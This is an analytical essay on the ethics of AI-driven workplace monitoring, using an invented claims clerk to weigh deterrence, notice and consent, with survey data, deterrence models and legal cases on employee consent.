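# The ethics of AI-driven employee monitoring: notice, consent, and deterrence versus surveillance

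## How AI monitoring of employees works and how common it is

Employee monitoring is an employer's collection of information about what its staff do at work. For most of the twentieth century, employers relied on supervisors and time clocks. Monitoring by technical means, such as logs, cameras, screenshots or message archives, is called electronic monitoring. Academics usually define it as the "computerized collection, storage, analysis, and reporting" of information about employees' productive activities. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) follows this definition through three decades of studies. In AI-driven monitoring, a model also interprets what the employer has collected, for example by labelling a chat message as a possible leak.

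Employers use AI monitoring to combat theft, leaks, misconduct and idleness. Many consider it legitimate if employees know about it and it is meant to deter wrongdoing, with punishment as a last resort. Some critics respond that knowing about monitoring is different from agreeing to it, and others argue that certain kinds of monitoring are wrong even when employers disclose them. Much of this disagreement depends on what the systems do.

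### From capture to decision

Ines, an invented employee, settles claims for an insurance company with 900 staff and works from home two days a week. When she logs on, a program on her work laptop starts recording which application she has open, counting her keystrokes and mouse movements, and saving an image of her screen every ten minutes. The company's mail and chat servers keep a copy of each message she sends. The telephone system records and transcribes her calls, her badge logs which door she came in by, and her work phone transmits its location.

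GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a 2025 report by the audit agency of the US Congress, lists cameras, screenshots, and keyboard, mouse and voice tools among the ways employers monitor offices. According to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), researchers at three US universities found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names and email addresses with hundreds of outside data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it.

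Ines tells a colleague by chat that she is sending a client file to her personal email so she can finish it that night. A few minutes later, the monitoring program saves a screenshot showing a table of customer names beside a personal webmail window. Her employer has already described in plain language the conduct it wants to find, such as data leaks, harassment, or job-hunting on company time. A language model compares Ines's message with those descriptions and returns a label, often with a score for the strength of the match and a line of explanation. A vision model does the same with the screenshot.

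Suppose the software labels the message "possible data leak" at 0.7 and the screenshot at 0.9. The company has set its threshold at 0.8, so the screenshot produces a flag, which marks an item or a person for attention before any human has judged it. The software attaches the message to the same case and adds points to a running risk score for Ines. Because the score accumulates over weeks, it can single her out even if no single item ever crosses the threshold. Management chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more leaks but also flags more innocent people.

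A security analyst then opens the case and finds the message, the image and the model's explanation on one page. A careful analyst would ask whether Ines's manager had approved the transfer, or whether the company's remote access had failed that week, but a hurried one reads the model's conclusion first. Emily Hartstone, the founder of an AI governance company, warns in TechTarget's *Ethical AI surveillance balances oversight and transparency* that the reviewer may "simply end up reviewing the AI's conclusion". The human review would then add little human judgement.

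The last step is deciding whether to close the case, telephone Ines, warn her in writing or pass the matter to human resources. Some systems do this without any human involvement. FM magazine's *How AI is changing the way companies watch workers* quotes Kayas, a researcher who describes algorithms that collect and evaluate the data, decide whether to reward or punish the employee, and carry out the decision. GAO interviewed stakeholders from 11 organisations, and eight of those stakeholders named employment decisions without human review as a way employers could misuse monitoring data.

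### What language and vision models change

Older monitoring tools counted activity or matched keywords. Activity counts measure how fast someone works but don't explain why. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that her clinic tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient. Many of her patients spoke little English, so she often worked through interpreters, which a record of minutes doesn't show. A keyword filter that searches for "confidential" stops every email with that word in its legal footer but lets Ines's message through, since it contains no suspicious word.

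A language model processes a whole sentence and the messages around it, so it can detect meanings that nobody listed in advance. A vision model can turn a picture of a screen into a description of what the person was doing. Kirill Meshyk of the data company Unidata told TechTarget that traditional monitoring is a "recorder" and AI monitoring an "interpreter".

The change also removes a protection that nobody designed, which was the time it took to read employees' records. Ines's company saves 48 images per person in an eight-hour day, or 43,200 for its whole staff. At five seconds an image, one person would need 60 hours to view a single day's images, so nobody looked until a dispute arose. A model can in effect read the whole archive, including messages that staff wrote years before the company bought the model. This can also help employees, because a colleague doesn't need to open an innocent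 message that the model has discarded.

Many current products combine older keyword matching with newer AI interpretation. One example is Burger King's headset assistant, which runs on an OpenAI model and which the chain's owner was testing in 500 US restaurants in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Workers can ask it how to make a menu item, and it can also track words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share the results with managers. The company says the system is active only while a customer is at the drive-through (Deseret News, 2026). Counting polite words is keyword matching, but The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners* reports that the company is also working on capturing tone of voice, which requires interpretation. Burger King calls the system a coaching tool and says it will not use it to score individuals, according to McQuarrie's (2026) *A Voice-Enabled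 Burger King Chatbot is Coming to BK Assistant*. Managers can, however, ask for a friendliness reading for their own restaurant, which comes close to a reading for an individual on a late shift with only two people at the window.

### Four uses of the same data

The arguments about monitoring depend heavily on why an employer wants the data. The use closest to Ines's case is security, where the employer is looking for insider risk, the risk that someone with legitimate access harms the organisation, on purpose or by mistake. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's research centre, found that 73% of workers in gambling and betting reported camera monitoring, against 14% of EU workers overall. The study tentatively attributes this to the danger of theft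 and fraud. The gambling group numbered only 128 people, so the 73% figure is imprecise, but the gap is too wide to be explained by sampling error.

Employers also monitor staff for legal compliance, when a law or a regulator expects them to keep records or detect offences by employees. Banks are the standard example, since financial rules commonly require them to keep certain communications and check them for abuse. In the same European data, 31% of workers in banking reported that their employer monitored their calls and emails, compared with 12% of all workers.

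Productivity monitoring covers pace, hours, attendance and service quality. Examples include Burger King's word counts and a tool that the data company Palantir is building for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to track employees' return to the office. Federal spending records show that the USDA contract began on 1 May 2026 with an initial $3.9 million and could grow to $13.3 million (Wimbish, 2026). The contract description on the procurement site HigherGov mentions mapping employees to facilities, building use and office capacity. The department already had much of the data, and the USDA Office of Inspector General (2026) had used badge records to show that average daily occupancy at selected sites rose from 1,537 to 3,745 after the order to return. None of the functions in the contract description needs a model that interprets content, so the tool as described is electronic monitoring,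 and it is doubtful whether it is AI-driven. Press coverage of workplace AI often fails to distinguish the two.

The newest use of monitoring is collecting data to train AI. Employers record people working so that a model can learn to do the work, even if no one is under suspicion or behind on a target. Meta built an internal monitoring tool for this purpose and, according to TechTarget, scaled it back in June 2026 after employees objected.

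One data set can serve several of these uses. Nissan films assembly workers at its plant in Canton, Mississippi, and uses software to analyse their movements. TechTarget reports that the carmaker first explored the system for efficiency and training and only later saw that it could identify ergonomic risks. JPMorgan has run a pilot that compares the hours junior bankers report with the bank's records of their keystrokes, video calls and meetings, in a profession with a history of 100-hour weeks. People Managing People's *Coaching and Surveillance Come in the Same Tool* relays a Financial Times report that the bank says the comparison is "about awareness" and will play no part in performance evaluation. Nothing in the data itself prevents other uses. Ines's screenshot could likewise go unchanged to the security team, a regulator, her line manager or a training set.

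### Notice, consent, deterrence and covert monitoring

Notice means telling employees that their employer monitors them, how it does so and why. It does not require their agreement. A line in the staff handbook about screenshots is a minimal form of notice. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026) found that about 38% of US union members surveyed reported a contract clause on automated management or surveillance, and that the most common type was a duty to notify workers.

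Consent is informed, specific and free agreement that the employee can refuse or withdraw without penalty. If an employee must sign the monitoring policy to keep her job, her signature proves that she had notice, but it is doubtful that she consented. TechTarget describes software from the learning company 5app that comes closer to consent. It analyses meetings for communication skills only where participants opt in, and employees can remove it from a conversation that turns confidential.

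Deterrence means preventing an act by making people expect to be caught and face consequences, so it requires at least some notice. Covert monitoring, which the employer has not disclosed to employees, can detect theft but cannot deter it until they find out.

### How common monitoring is

In July 2024, the polling firm YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,273 US workers for *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024), a study for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a US research and grantmaking body. About 68% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring. The share was 88% in organisations with 1,000 or more workers and 43% in those with fewer than ten. Black workers reported monitoring more often (82%) than Hispanic workers (73%) or White workers (65%), which Hertel-Fernandez attributes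 to the occupations and industries in which they work.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 employed US adults from 7 to 13 October 2024 for *Most Americans Feel Good About Their Job Security but Not Their Pay* (2024). The monitoring results, which exclude the self-employed, appear in the chapter *How Americans view their jobs*. The European study by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues surveyed 70,316 people by telephone across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025.

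| What the employer monitors | US employees, Pew Research Center | US workers, Hertel-Fernandez | EU workers, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 54% | – | 37% |
| Messages, calls or emails | 44% | – | 12% |
| Speed or productivity | 43% | 37% | – |
| Location | 37% | 27% | 8% (vehicles only) |
| Use of computers or other devices | 35% | 52% | 11% |
| Cameras | – | 45% | 14% |

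Wording makes a large difference in the two US columns. Hertel-Fernandez counted smartphones and tablets as well as computers and got 52%, while Pew got 35%. The gap between the United States and Europe is harder to attribute to measurement. Pew's figure for messages excludes employees with no work account, who are fewer than one in five. Even if none of them were monitored, the US share would still be above 35%, roughly three times the European one. Differences in the law and in what workers know may account for some of this gap.

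The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found higher rates when it surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* puts the share of firms with at least one monitoring tool at 90% in the United States, 67% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 32% in Japan. A firm counts even if its only tool logs working time, and the OECD attributes its high totals to a broad definition. The most relevant item on its list is software that monitors the "content or tone" of conversations, calls or emails. According to TUAC (2025), the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations, but the OECD's category includes tools without any AI. None of these surveys reliably measures how many employers use a model to interpret what their staff write.

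Figures from companies with a commercial interest deserve more suspicion. ExpressVPN's *U.S. survey* of 1,500 employers and 1,500 employees reports that over 73% of companies use online monitoring tools, but ExpressVPN sells privacy software and benefits when people worry about monitoring. Market researchers' figures are also inconsistent. Kalischko and Riedl cite a 2019 estimate by the research firm Gartner that almost 80% of companies would be using monitoring software in 2020. Hertel-Fernandez cites a later Gartner finding that use among large businesses had doubled since the start of the pandemic to about 60%, which implies about 30% in early 2020. Gartner may have defined monitoring differently in each case, but quoting either figure alone would be misleading.

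Among the US employees Pew surveyed, 69% thought the amount of monitoring they knew about was about right and 12% thought it was too close. But every worker survey is limited by what workers know. Hertel-Fernandez warns that US employers mostly have no duty to disclose these tools, so workers may miss monitoring that exists or suspect monitoring that does not. Information Age's *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) summarises a University of Technology Sydney study, which concluded that most workers do not know the true extent of the surveillance they are under. Surveys barely capture covert monitoring in particular, because employers have not told workers about it.

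## The view that openly announced monitoring is a fair deterrent

Employers who defend monitoring usually defend the kind that staff know about. They argue that they have to protect clients, secrets and people's safety, that preventing a theft is better than punishing one, and that honest employees lose little when everyone can read the rules. The argument is worth taking seriously, partly because monitoring often protects outsiders rather than the employer.

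### Duties to clients, and benefits to honest staff

Some employers are legally required to monitor staff. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, requires each firm under *3110. Supervision* to review its staff's correspondence and internal messages about its securities business. A qualified supervisor must carry out the review and record it in writing. Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) note in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* that an executive order also requires formal insider threat programmes at US government organisations and contractors that handle classified information.

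Ines's insurance company may face no rule as specific as these, but it holds the private details of people who can't see what its staff do with them. *How to Balance Insider Threats and Employee Privacy* (Kohen, 2020) describes an American Express employee who stole customer data in 2019 for use in identity fraud, and a former Yahoo employee who pleaded guilty to stealing sexual images from more than 6,000 customer accounts. In both cases, only the company could watch the employee on the customers' behalf. Monitoring staff can therefore protect customers' privacy, and a critic who objects on privacy grounds has to weigh that as well as the employees' privacy.

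The size of the danger from insiders is harder to establish. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) defends focused monitoring aimed at insider threats. It cites a finding by DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, that 15% of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property with them. But it also reports that most insiders who cause harm do so unintentionally, and that human error accounts for 80% of their harmful acts. Announcing monitoring may make careless employees more careful, but it does little to stop a tired clerk from mistyping an address. The duty to protect clients therefore justifies training and tighter access to files at least as much as it justifies deterrence.

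Where deterrence applies, its main attraction is that it spares both the victim and the would-be offender. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, quotes the Enlightenment philosopher Cesare Beccaria: "it is better to prevent crimes than punish them". If an employee at Ines's company decides against selling a client list, the clients keep their privacy and the employee keeps a job, whereas catching the employee a week after the sale would achieve neither.

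Defenders add that open monitoring protects honest staff from suspicion. Suppose a client file leaks and twelve people had access to it. Without records, all twelve are suspects, and a manager may act on a hunch or a grudge. A log of who opened the file could clear eleven of them in an afternoon. It might also clear the twelfth, Ines, if it showed that her manager had approved the transfer.

The argument that openly announced monitoring is a fair deterrent is a good one for access logs, but it gives much less support to some other forms of monitoring. A running risk score attaches some suspicion to everyone who has one, so it clears nobody. The claim that honest staff lose little also depends on how much the employer collects. The company learns almost nothing about an employee's life from a log of opened client files, but a screenshot every ten minutes will sooner or later capture a message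 to a doctor.

### How deterrence works

The standard account of deterrence treats wrongdoing as a choice. Nagin traces its modern form to the economist Gary Becker, who published it in 1968. Williams and Hawkins (1986), in *Perceptual Research on General Deterrence*, describe a person who weighs the costs and rewards of a criminal act against those of the alternatives. In its simplest form, the person breaks the rule when

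G > p × S

where G is the gain from breaking the rule, p is the chance of being noticed as the person perceives it, and S is the cost of the sanction that follows.

Suppose an employee could gain 100 by selling a client list and would lose 1,000, in the same units, if the company noticed. The employee thinks the chance of being noticed is 2%, so the expected sanction is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. That is less than the gain, so the employee sells the list. If the company then announces that software will check transfers of client data, and the employee's estimate rises to 15%, the expected sanction becomes 150 and selling the list is no longer worth it. The expected sanction equals the gain when the estimate is 10%.

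The important quantity is the perceived chance, because people can only respond to a risk they know about. The Yale social psychologist Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reports that people's estimates are often far from the true risk and that behaviour follows the estimate. This is why covert monitoring can catch people but can't deter them:

| | Actual chance of being noticed | Perceived chance | Expected sanction | Outcome |
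|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 2% | 2% | 20 | Employee sells the list |
| Covert monitoring | 15% | 2% | 20 | Employee sells the list |
| Announced monitoring | 15% | 15% | 150 | Employee does not sell |

If 100 employees face this choice under covert monitoring, all 100 sell and the company catches about 15. Under announced monitoring, none sell. Covert monitoring deters only once dismissals start rumours, and by then it is no longer really covert. An employer may still have a reason to investigate one suspect in secret, which the law has its own tests for, but that reason can't be deterrence.

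The example is simpler than real life. Tyler cites a suggestion by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster that a perceived risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. If that holds in offices, the rise from 2% to 15% would change little or nothing. Employees also differ in what they stand to gain. Someone with a gambling debt might value the client list at 200, and a 15% risk would not stop them.

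Deterrent effects in research on crime are mostly modest. In one study of drug laws that Tyler describes, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. He also reports that deterrence works better against economically motivated offences, such as burglary, than against those committed in the heat of the moment. On that basis, announced monitoring is more likely to deter an employee from selling a client list than to deter an angry employee from deleting a database on the way out. These findings come mainly from crime and policing, and only workplace studies can show how far they apply to employees.

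An announcement can also raise the perceived chance of being caught without changing the actual chance. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until the public realised that the risk of being caught was still low, and offending then returned to its old level. An employer could do the same by announcing an AI system it barely uses. The effect would probably fade as people broke the rules without consequence. Until then, the employer would be deceiving its staff, which is hard to reconcile with a defence of monitoring that rests on openness.

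AI removes one obstacle to deterrence, the cost of watching people, which Tyler names as a central limit. A model that processes every screenshot can keep the actual chance of detection high for years. How much this deters staff still depends on what they believe about the system, including whether they think its flags are accurate.

In the calculation, raising the sanction works as well as raising the chance of detection. At a 2% chance, a sanction of 6,000 gives an expected penalty of 120, which is enough to protect the client list. Nagin, however, reads the evidence as showing that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He suggests that informal consequences, such as the censure of friends and family or a loss of standing, may explain part of this because they can begin as soon as someone is caught. Defenders of monitoring can therefore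 argue that it lets an employer rely on the likelihood of discovery instead of severe penalties.

### What "a deterrent, not a punishment" can mean

Makers of monitoring software often recommend using it for improvement rather than punishment, according to the Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre. Employers make a similar promise when they call monitoring "a deterrent, not a punishment". Taken literally, the phrase can't be right, because if there is no punishment, the expected punishment is zero even when detection is certain.

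Nagin makes the same point with a randomised trial on unpaid court fines. The threat of even a short, imminent jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay. The researchers called the effect "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin points out that they did not call it the miracle of certainty. Certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows, though the consequence need not be harsh. An employer who uses the phrase sincerely must therefore mean something narrower, and could mean at least three things.

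The company's aim may be prevention. It would rather stop thefts than dismiss thieves, and it measures success by how few cases it has. This fits the deterrence model, but Ines still can't tell from it what will happen to her, because a company that sincerely hopes never to dismiss anyone may still dismiss her.

The phrase can also describe a limit on how the company uses the data, under which records collected to find leaks never count in discipline over productivity. Ines could still lose her job for selling client data, but not for the forty minutes without a keystroke that appear in the same log. JPMorgan made a promise of this kind when it said that its comparison of junior bankers' hours would play no part in performance evaluation. The limit does not weaken deterrence, since the chance of noticing a leak and the sanction for it stay the same. An employer whose only concern is leaks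 therefore has little reason to refuse it.

Finally, the employer may mean that its first response to a flag is a conversation. Aviation has the best-developed version of this approach. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a trial of a voluntary programme in which airlines analyse data from routine flights. Software flags events that exceed preset limits, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes how a team that includes pilots' representatives then checks whether the event is valid, because an unusual reading may have an innocent explanation.

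The team normally can't see who was flying. Only a "gatekeeper", typically a pilot chosen by the pilots' association, can link an event to a crew, and only for a limited time. Nobody may follow up with an individual pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper normally makes the contact.

Airlines and pilots' associations said they would stop taking part unless the FAA wrote protection into its regulations. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) barred the agency from using data from approved programmes in enforcement action against airlines or their employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA's *Supporting Statement A* reports that 57 operators have a programme and that the Air Line Pilots Association wrote in support of it in 2026.

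The aviation example is useful here because it makes an exception for deliberate acts. Airlines mostly look for errors and unsafe routines, which a threat would do little to prevent and might lead employees to hide. A conversation is the right response to a mistake, and it would also suit Ines, who wanted to finish a file at home, but it is a weak response to theft. If a talk with the security team is as bad for an employee as losing 50, a 15% chance of one amounts to an expected loss of 7.50, against a gain of 100. A company that wants to deter theft needs to have a harsher penalty available and tell employees about it.

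The deterrence model also gives some support to the claim that monitoring is "not a punishment", though people who make that claim seldom mention it. To deter a theft worth 100, the sanction must exceed 100 divided by the perceived chance of being noticed. That is 5,000 at a 2% chance, about 667 at 15%, and 200 at 50%. An employer whose staff expect it to notice most thefts can therefore use milder punishments, perhaps a written warning and the loss of some access. Someone who objects mainly to the monitoring will not think milder punishment justifies more of it.

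### The line between deterrence and surveillance

Defenders of open monitoring often use the word "surveillance" only for practices they reject. Security Magazine describes monitoring as transparent and "consent-based", and surveillance as the covert tracking of employees without their consent. Most employers don't meet this standard, since an announcement alone is not consent. The UK's National Protective Security Authority sets a more modest standard in *Monitoring and Assessment*, which asks for a monitoring capability that is "transparent, legal, ethical and proportionate", under a single point of accountability, to keep an insider risk from becoming an insider act.

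Words like these need practical content. A defender who takes both deterrence and fairness seriously would hold an employer to roughly these conditions:

| Condition | Deterrence | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Named harms | The company lists what it is looking for, such as theft of client data | It collects what it can and decides later what matters |
| Known rules | Staff can read which conduct is forbidden | Staff learn of a rule when someone accuses them |
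| Defined triggers | An analyst opens a record only after a flag that meets a written test | An analyst can browse anyone's record |
| Limited access | A small security team sees the data | Line managers can look up their own staff |
| Same rules for managers | Directors' messages go through the same checks | Monitoring stops above a certain grade |
| Right to contest | Ines sees the evidence and can answer it | Ines hears only the outcome |

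Some of these conditions follow from deterrence itself. Monitoring can't deter people from conduct they don't know is forbidden, so the harms and rules have to be public. AI makes this harder to guarantee, because an employer can change what a language model looks for by rewriting a sentence. Publishing the staff policy is not enough if the description in the software differs from it. Employers may reply that full disclosure helps thieves avoid detection. That is a fair reason to keep the threshold score private, but employers can still publish the kinds of conduct that produce a flag.

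Narrow triggers also serve employers' own interests. Gelman and colleagues warn that excessive monitoring can generate so many alerts that they obscure real signs of an insider threat, and recommend collecting only what the task requires.

The remaining conditions are mainly about fairness. FINRA bars supervisors from supervising themselves, and from reporting to the people they supervise or having their pay set by them, except at firms that document that this is impossible. It also requires firms to promptly tell staff about the written procedures relevant to them. A company outside finance could copy both rules fairly easily. Exempting senior managers from monitoring would be particularly hard to defend on security grounds, since they often have access to the most valuable information.

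Fair procedure may also make people more willing to follow rules. Tyler argues that people comply mainly when they regard an authority as legitimate, and that legitimacy depends heavily on how the authority treats them. People want a chance to state their case, neutral decisions and an explanation. He describes a study in which police trained in these principles saturated high-crime areas, and crime fell while the police gained legitimacy. Policing streets is very different from monitoring employees with software, but the study is some evidence that close monitoring and fair treatment are compatible.

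### Positive deterrence

The conditions above limit how an employer watches people, but some researchers on insider risk have also asked why an employee would want to harm the company. A group at Carnegie Mellon University calls its answer "positive deterrence", which *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* defines as workforce practices that promote the mutual interests of employees and their organisation in ways that reduce insider risk. Examples include flexible work, fair pay, constructive supervision and help for employees in difficulty. The article contrasts these with "command-and-control" measures, such as rules, technical restrictions and monitoring.

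The name stretches the usual meaning of deterrence, because support does not make anyone expect to be caught. In the deterrence model, support reduces the gain. Suppose an employee would gain 100 from selling the client list, and 85 of that is the satisfaction of getting even with an unfair manager. Better treatment removes that part and leaves 15, which is less than the expected sanction of 20 that applied before the company announced any monitoring. The theft is no longer worthwhile, and the company has not had to watch anyone more closely.

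The article bases its case for this approach on the observation that most insiders who cause incidents began as loyal employees. Stress at work or at home can change that, especially if the organisation handles the situation badly. Heavier controls can then make things worse, since people may resent limits on their freedom and privacy. The article concludes that there is a natural limit to the security that control alone can achieve.

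The evidence from the group's early work is thin. Moore and colleagues rated three cases in which disgruntled insiders had done deliberate harm. Perceived organisational support, meaning how far employees believe the organisation values them and treats them fairly, was negative in all three. Engagement with the job was negative in two, and connection with co-workers in one. The researchers then surveyed specialists who worked on insider threats. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017) reports answers from 23 of about 90 organisations. A one-point rise in the support score went with a statistically significant fall of about one point in the score for cyber misbehaviour (slope −1.04).

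Only one person answered for each organisation, estimating both how supported the staff felt and how often they misbehaved. A respondent with a low opinion of the employer could easily have rated both negatively. Frequent misbehaviour could also have led some organisations to treat their staff more harshly, rather than harsh treatment causing the misbehaviour. Moore and colleagues say the result can't be generalised to organisations at large.

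Wider workplace research reaches similar conclusions, and the group relies on it heavily. Parsons (2023), in *Advancing an Organizational Health Perspective*, also treats a healthy organisation as protection against insider threats. But Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, caution that many established personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them. They define insider risk as the security risk of trusting people, and argue that personnel security should build trust as well as reduce risk.

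Monitoring that deters misconduct may also weaken employees' own reasons for behaving well. Tyler reviews a long line of research suggesting that threats and rewards have this effect. An employee who protects client data out of loyalty may come to see it as a matter of not getting caught. Tyler thinks fair procedures may prevent this, and the Carnegie Mellon group takes a similar position. It considers controls necessary and recommends pairing each one with a practice that offsets its harm.

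Under that approach, an employer that monitors staff would also give them more control over their work, because some evidence suggests this eases the dissatisfaction monitoring causes. Sanctions would come with a confidential grievance procedure. Investigators would have to look for evidence that clears a suspect as well as evidence that incriminates one. The group acknowledges that support can backfire, for instance when an organisation gives people more freedom than they are competent to handle.

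## The view that monitoring is fair when employees have agreed to it

The deterrence defence depends on results, so it fails if monitoring prevents little harm or treats staff unfairly. Another common defence, which doesn't depend on results, holds that monitoring is fair because employees have agreed to it. The agreement can be individual, with each employee agreeing for herself, or collective, with a union or an elected works council negotiating for everyone.

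### Ownership and exit

In the individual version of this argument, the company owns the laptop, the mail server and the building, so it may set the terms for using them. It has disclosed those terms, and nobody has to work there. An employee who knows the terms and stays has therefore accepted them.

Some US courts have reasoned this way. *Consenting Employees* (Willborn, 2006) cites a 1991 decision in which a federal court in Louisiana found that an employee had consented to drug testing because he kept working after his employer announced the policy. According to H2O's online casebook *Privacy and Consent*, consent can defeat a US workplace privacy claim partly because it can show that the employee had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

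The ownership part of the argument is weak. Arnet (2026), in *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor*, points out that people may not booby-trap their own houses, so owning something doesn't settle what the owner may do to others with it. He adds that employees often can't work without the employer's equipment. Ines, the claims clerk, can't bring her own computer, so using the company's laptop doesn't show that she agreed to anything. *Employee Privacy Rights* (2026) describes a New Jersey case, *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency*, in which an employee emailed her lawyer from a company laptop. The state's highest court held that she could reasonably expect those emails to be private because the employer's monitoring policy was ambiguous.

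Willborn, a US law professor, has a better argument for taking employees' agreement seriously. He thinks privacy is mainly a person's authority to decide who may learn what about her. Someone who shows a friend her diary hasn't lost any privacy, because she has used that authority. A court that ignored her decision in order to protect her privacy would be taking that authority away. Employers also have little reason to consult staff about an agreement that has no legal effect, and no reason to pay them for it. Willborn would have courts reject an employee's privacy claim if she had validly consented, even where the intrusion was severe and the employer's reason trivial.

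He is much stricter about what makes consent valid. The employee must be competent, know enough about what she is agreeing to, and be free enough to make a meaningful choice. He also denies that an announcement can replace consent. If the law gives the decision to the employee, the employer can't take it back by sending her a notice. So even a strong defender of employee consent does not accept that staying in the job after an announcement is enough to count as consent.

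### A clerk asked to sign

Ines, a claims clerk who has been with her company for six years, receives a new monitoring policy by email on Monday. One sentence reads, "The company may use automated tools, including AI, to monitor use of its systems for security, compliance and other legitimate business purposes." Below it is a box marked "I have read and agree to this policy". Anyone who hasn't ticked the box by Friday will lose access to the claims system, which clerks need to do their work. Ines ticks the box on Wednesday.

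Whether an employee has consented depends on the conditions for consent. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023) takes its conditions from Planned Parenthood's account of sexual consent, which has to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Fifteen people discussed these conditions in six focus groups. They imagined that their employer had introduced Amellio, an invented app that collects data from a work device and a wearable sensor and reports on the user's wellbeing. Using Amellio was optional, though managers encouraged it.

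Requiring enthusiasm for a term of employment seems too demanding. Several participants said they accept data collection as a trade-off, without enthusiasm, and people validly agree to night shifts in the same way. The other four conditions are reasonable, and Ines's case does badly on all of them.

Ines's consent isn't informed, because she doesn't know about the screenshots, the labels on her messages or the running risk score, and she can't know what the model will look for next month. Willborn cites a 1998 case in which a US appeals court held that general consent to a medical examination might not cover tests for highly private conditions. By the same reasoning, a clerk who agrees to "monitoring of systems" hasn't agreed to a model's inferences about her health or her plans to leave.

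**Specific.** The phrase "other legitimate business purposes" leaves nothing out. Ines might gladly accept a log of the client files she opens and refuse the screenshots, but she has only one box to tick. Some of Chowdhary and colleagues' participants who had built AI systems doubted that users could withhold one kind of data without breaking the tool. That may be true of an app that combines many signals to estimate mood, but Ines's company could easily switch off screenshots and keep access logs.

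To decide whether consent was free, Willborn would have a court weigh the intrusiveness of the demand, the seriousness of the employer's threat, and the strength of its business reason. The company has a good reason, since it holds its clients' private details, and he thinks employees are more likely to agree sincerely when they can see an important reason. But the threat is dismissal from a long-held job, which he ranks as the most serious, above refusing to hire someone and far above cutting a bonus.

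Intrusiveness is harder to weigh. People readily agree to small intrusions, so a court can accept vaguer evidence that they did, but the same threat is also more likely to force a small concession than a large one. Willborn says he might put up with an unwanted hug to keep three days' holiday, but would be very unlikely to accept an unwanted sexual relationship for it. Losing a job is a much bigger threat than losing a holiday, and would probably get Ines to tick the box for both the access logs and the screenshots.

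Consent is supposed to be revocable, but Ines can't untick the box without resigning, and even then the company keeps the screenshots it already has. One of Chowdhary and colleagues' participants compared consent to a front door that people pass through once and then forget. One-time consent is especially awkward for AI monitoring, because the company may replace the model several times without asking employees again.

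The company could fix some of this fairly easily by listing what it collects, offering a separate choice about each item, and letting staff decline the screenshots without losing access. Some staff would then give real consent to the screenshots, but the company would get none from the rest, which is presumably why employers seldom offer the choice. The problem is worse for a security system, because someone planning to steal client data would decline. Monitoring that has to cover everyone can't rest on each person's consent, so employers should defend it on other grounds.

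### What a signature proves

Suppose that 300 of the company's 900 employees would refuse the policy if refusing had no consequences. All 300 need their jobs, so they tick the box and the company collects 900 ticks. It would also have collected 900 if nobody had objected, so the total is no evidence about whether staff agree. If the box had been optional and 600 people had ticked it, those ticks would have been evidence of agreement.

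The ticks are still useful as evidence of notice. If Ines later claims that nobody told her about the policy, they help the company show that she received a particular version on a particular date. Canale and Soulis (2026) distinguish notice from consent in *Detecting Shadow AI*, which describes their program for finding unapproved AI tools on employees' Windows computers. When the program finds one, it shows the employee a notice and records the acknowledgement and the version of the text. They write that this acknowledgement "is information, not consent", because consent between an employer and its employees is rarely free. They also note that the record doesn't strictly prove who clicked.

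Wikborg Rein's *The WP29 Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* quotes European data-protection authorities as saying employee consent is "highly unlikely" to be a legal basis unless staff can refuse without adverse consequences.

Employers often don't ask permission even when asking would be easy. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* reports a July 2026 survey of 500 employed US adults, commissioned by Kolmogorov Law. Of the 167 whose meetings had included an AI notetaker, 34.7% said someone had always asked their permission first. The margin of error is about seven points, so the true figure is very unlikely to be a majority.

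### Agreement under economic dependence

Critics of relying on individual consent think better consent forms would not make monitoring fair. In *Watching the Watchers*, Blanche, who advises on ethics at The Ethics Centre in Australia, argues that consent is "compliance under duress" when it is a condition of employment and employees depend on the income.

Chowdhary and colleagues' participants described this pressure. Some said their employers expected agreement, and others feared disappointing a manager or damaging the relationship. US employees often get health insurance through their jobs, which makes it harder to leave. The researchers proposed a conversation in which staff could raise concerns with a manager, but one participant said this would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns". An autistic employee who fears that the software will reveal her autism may have to tell her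 manager that she is autistic to explain her concern.

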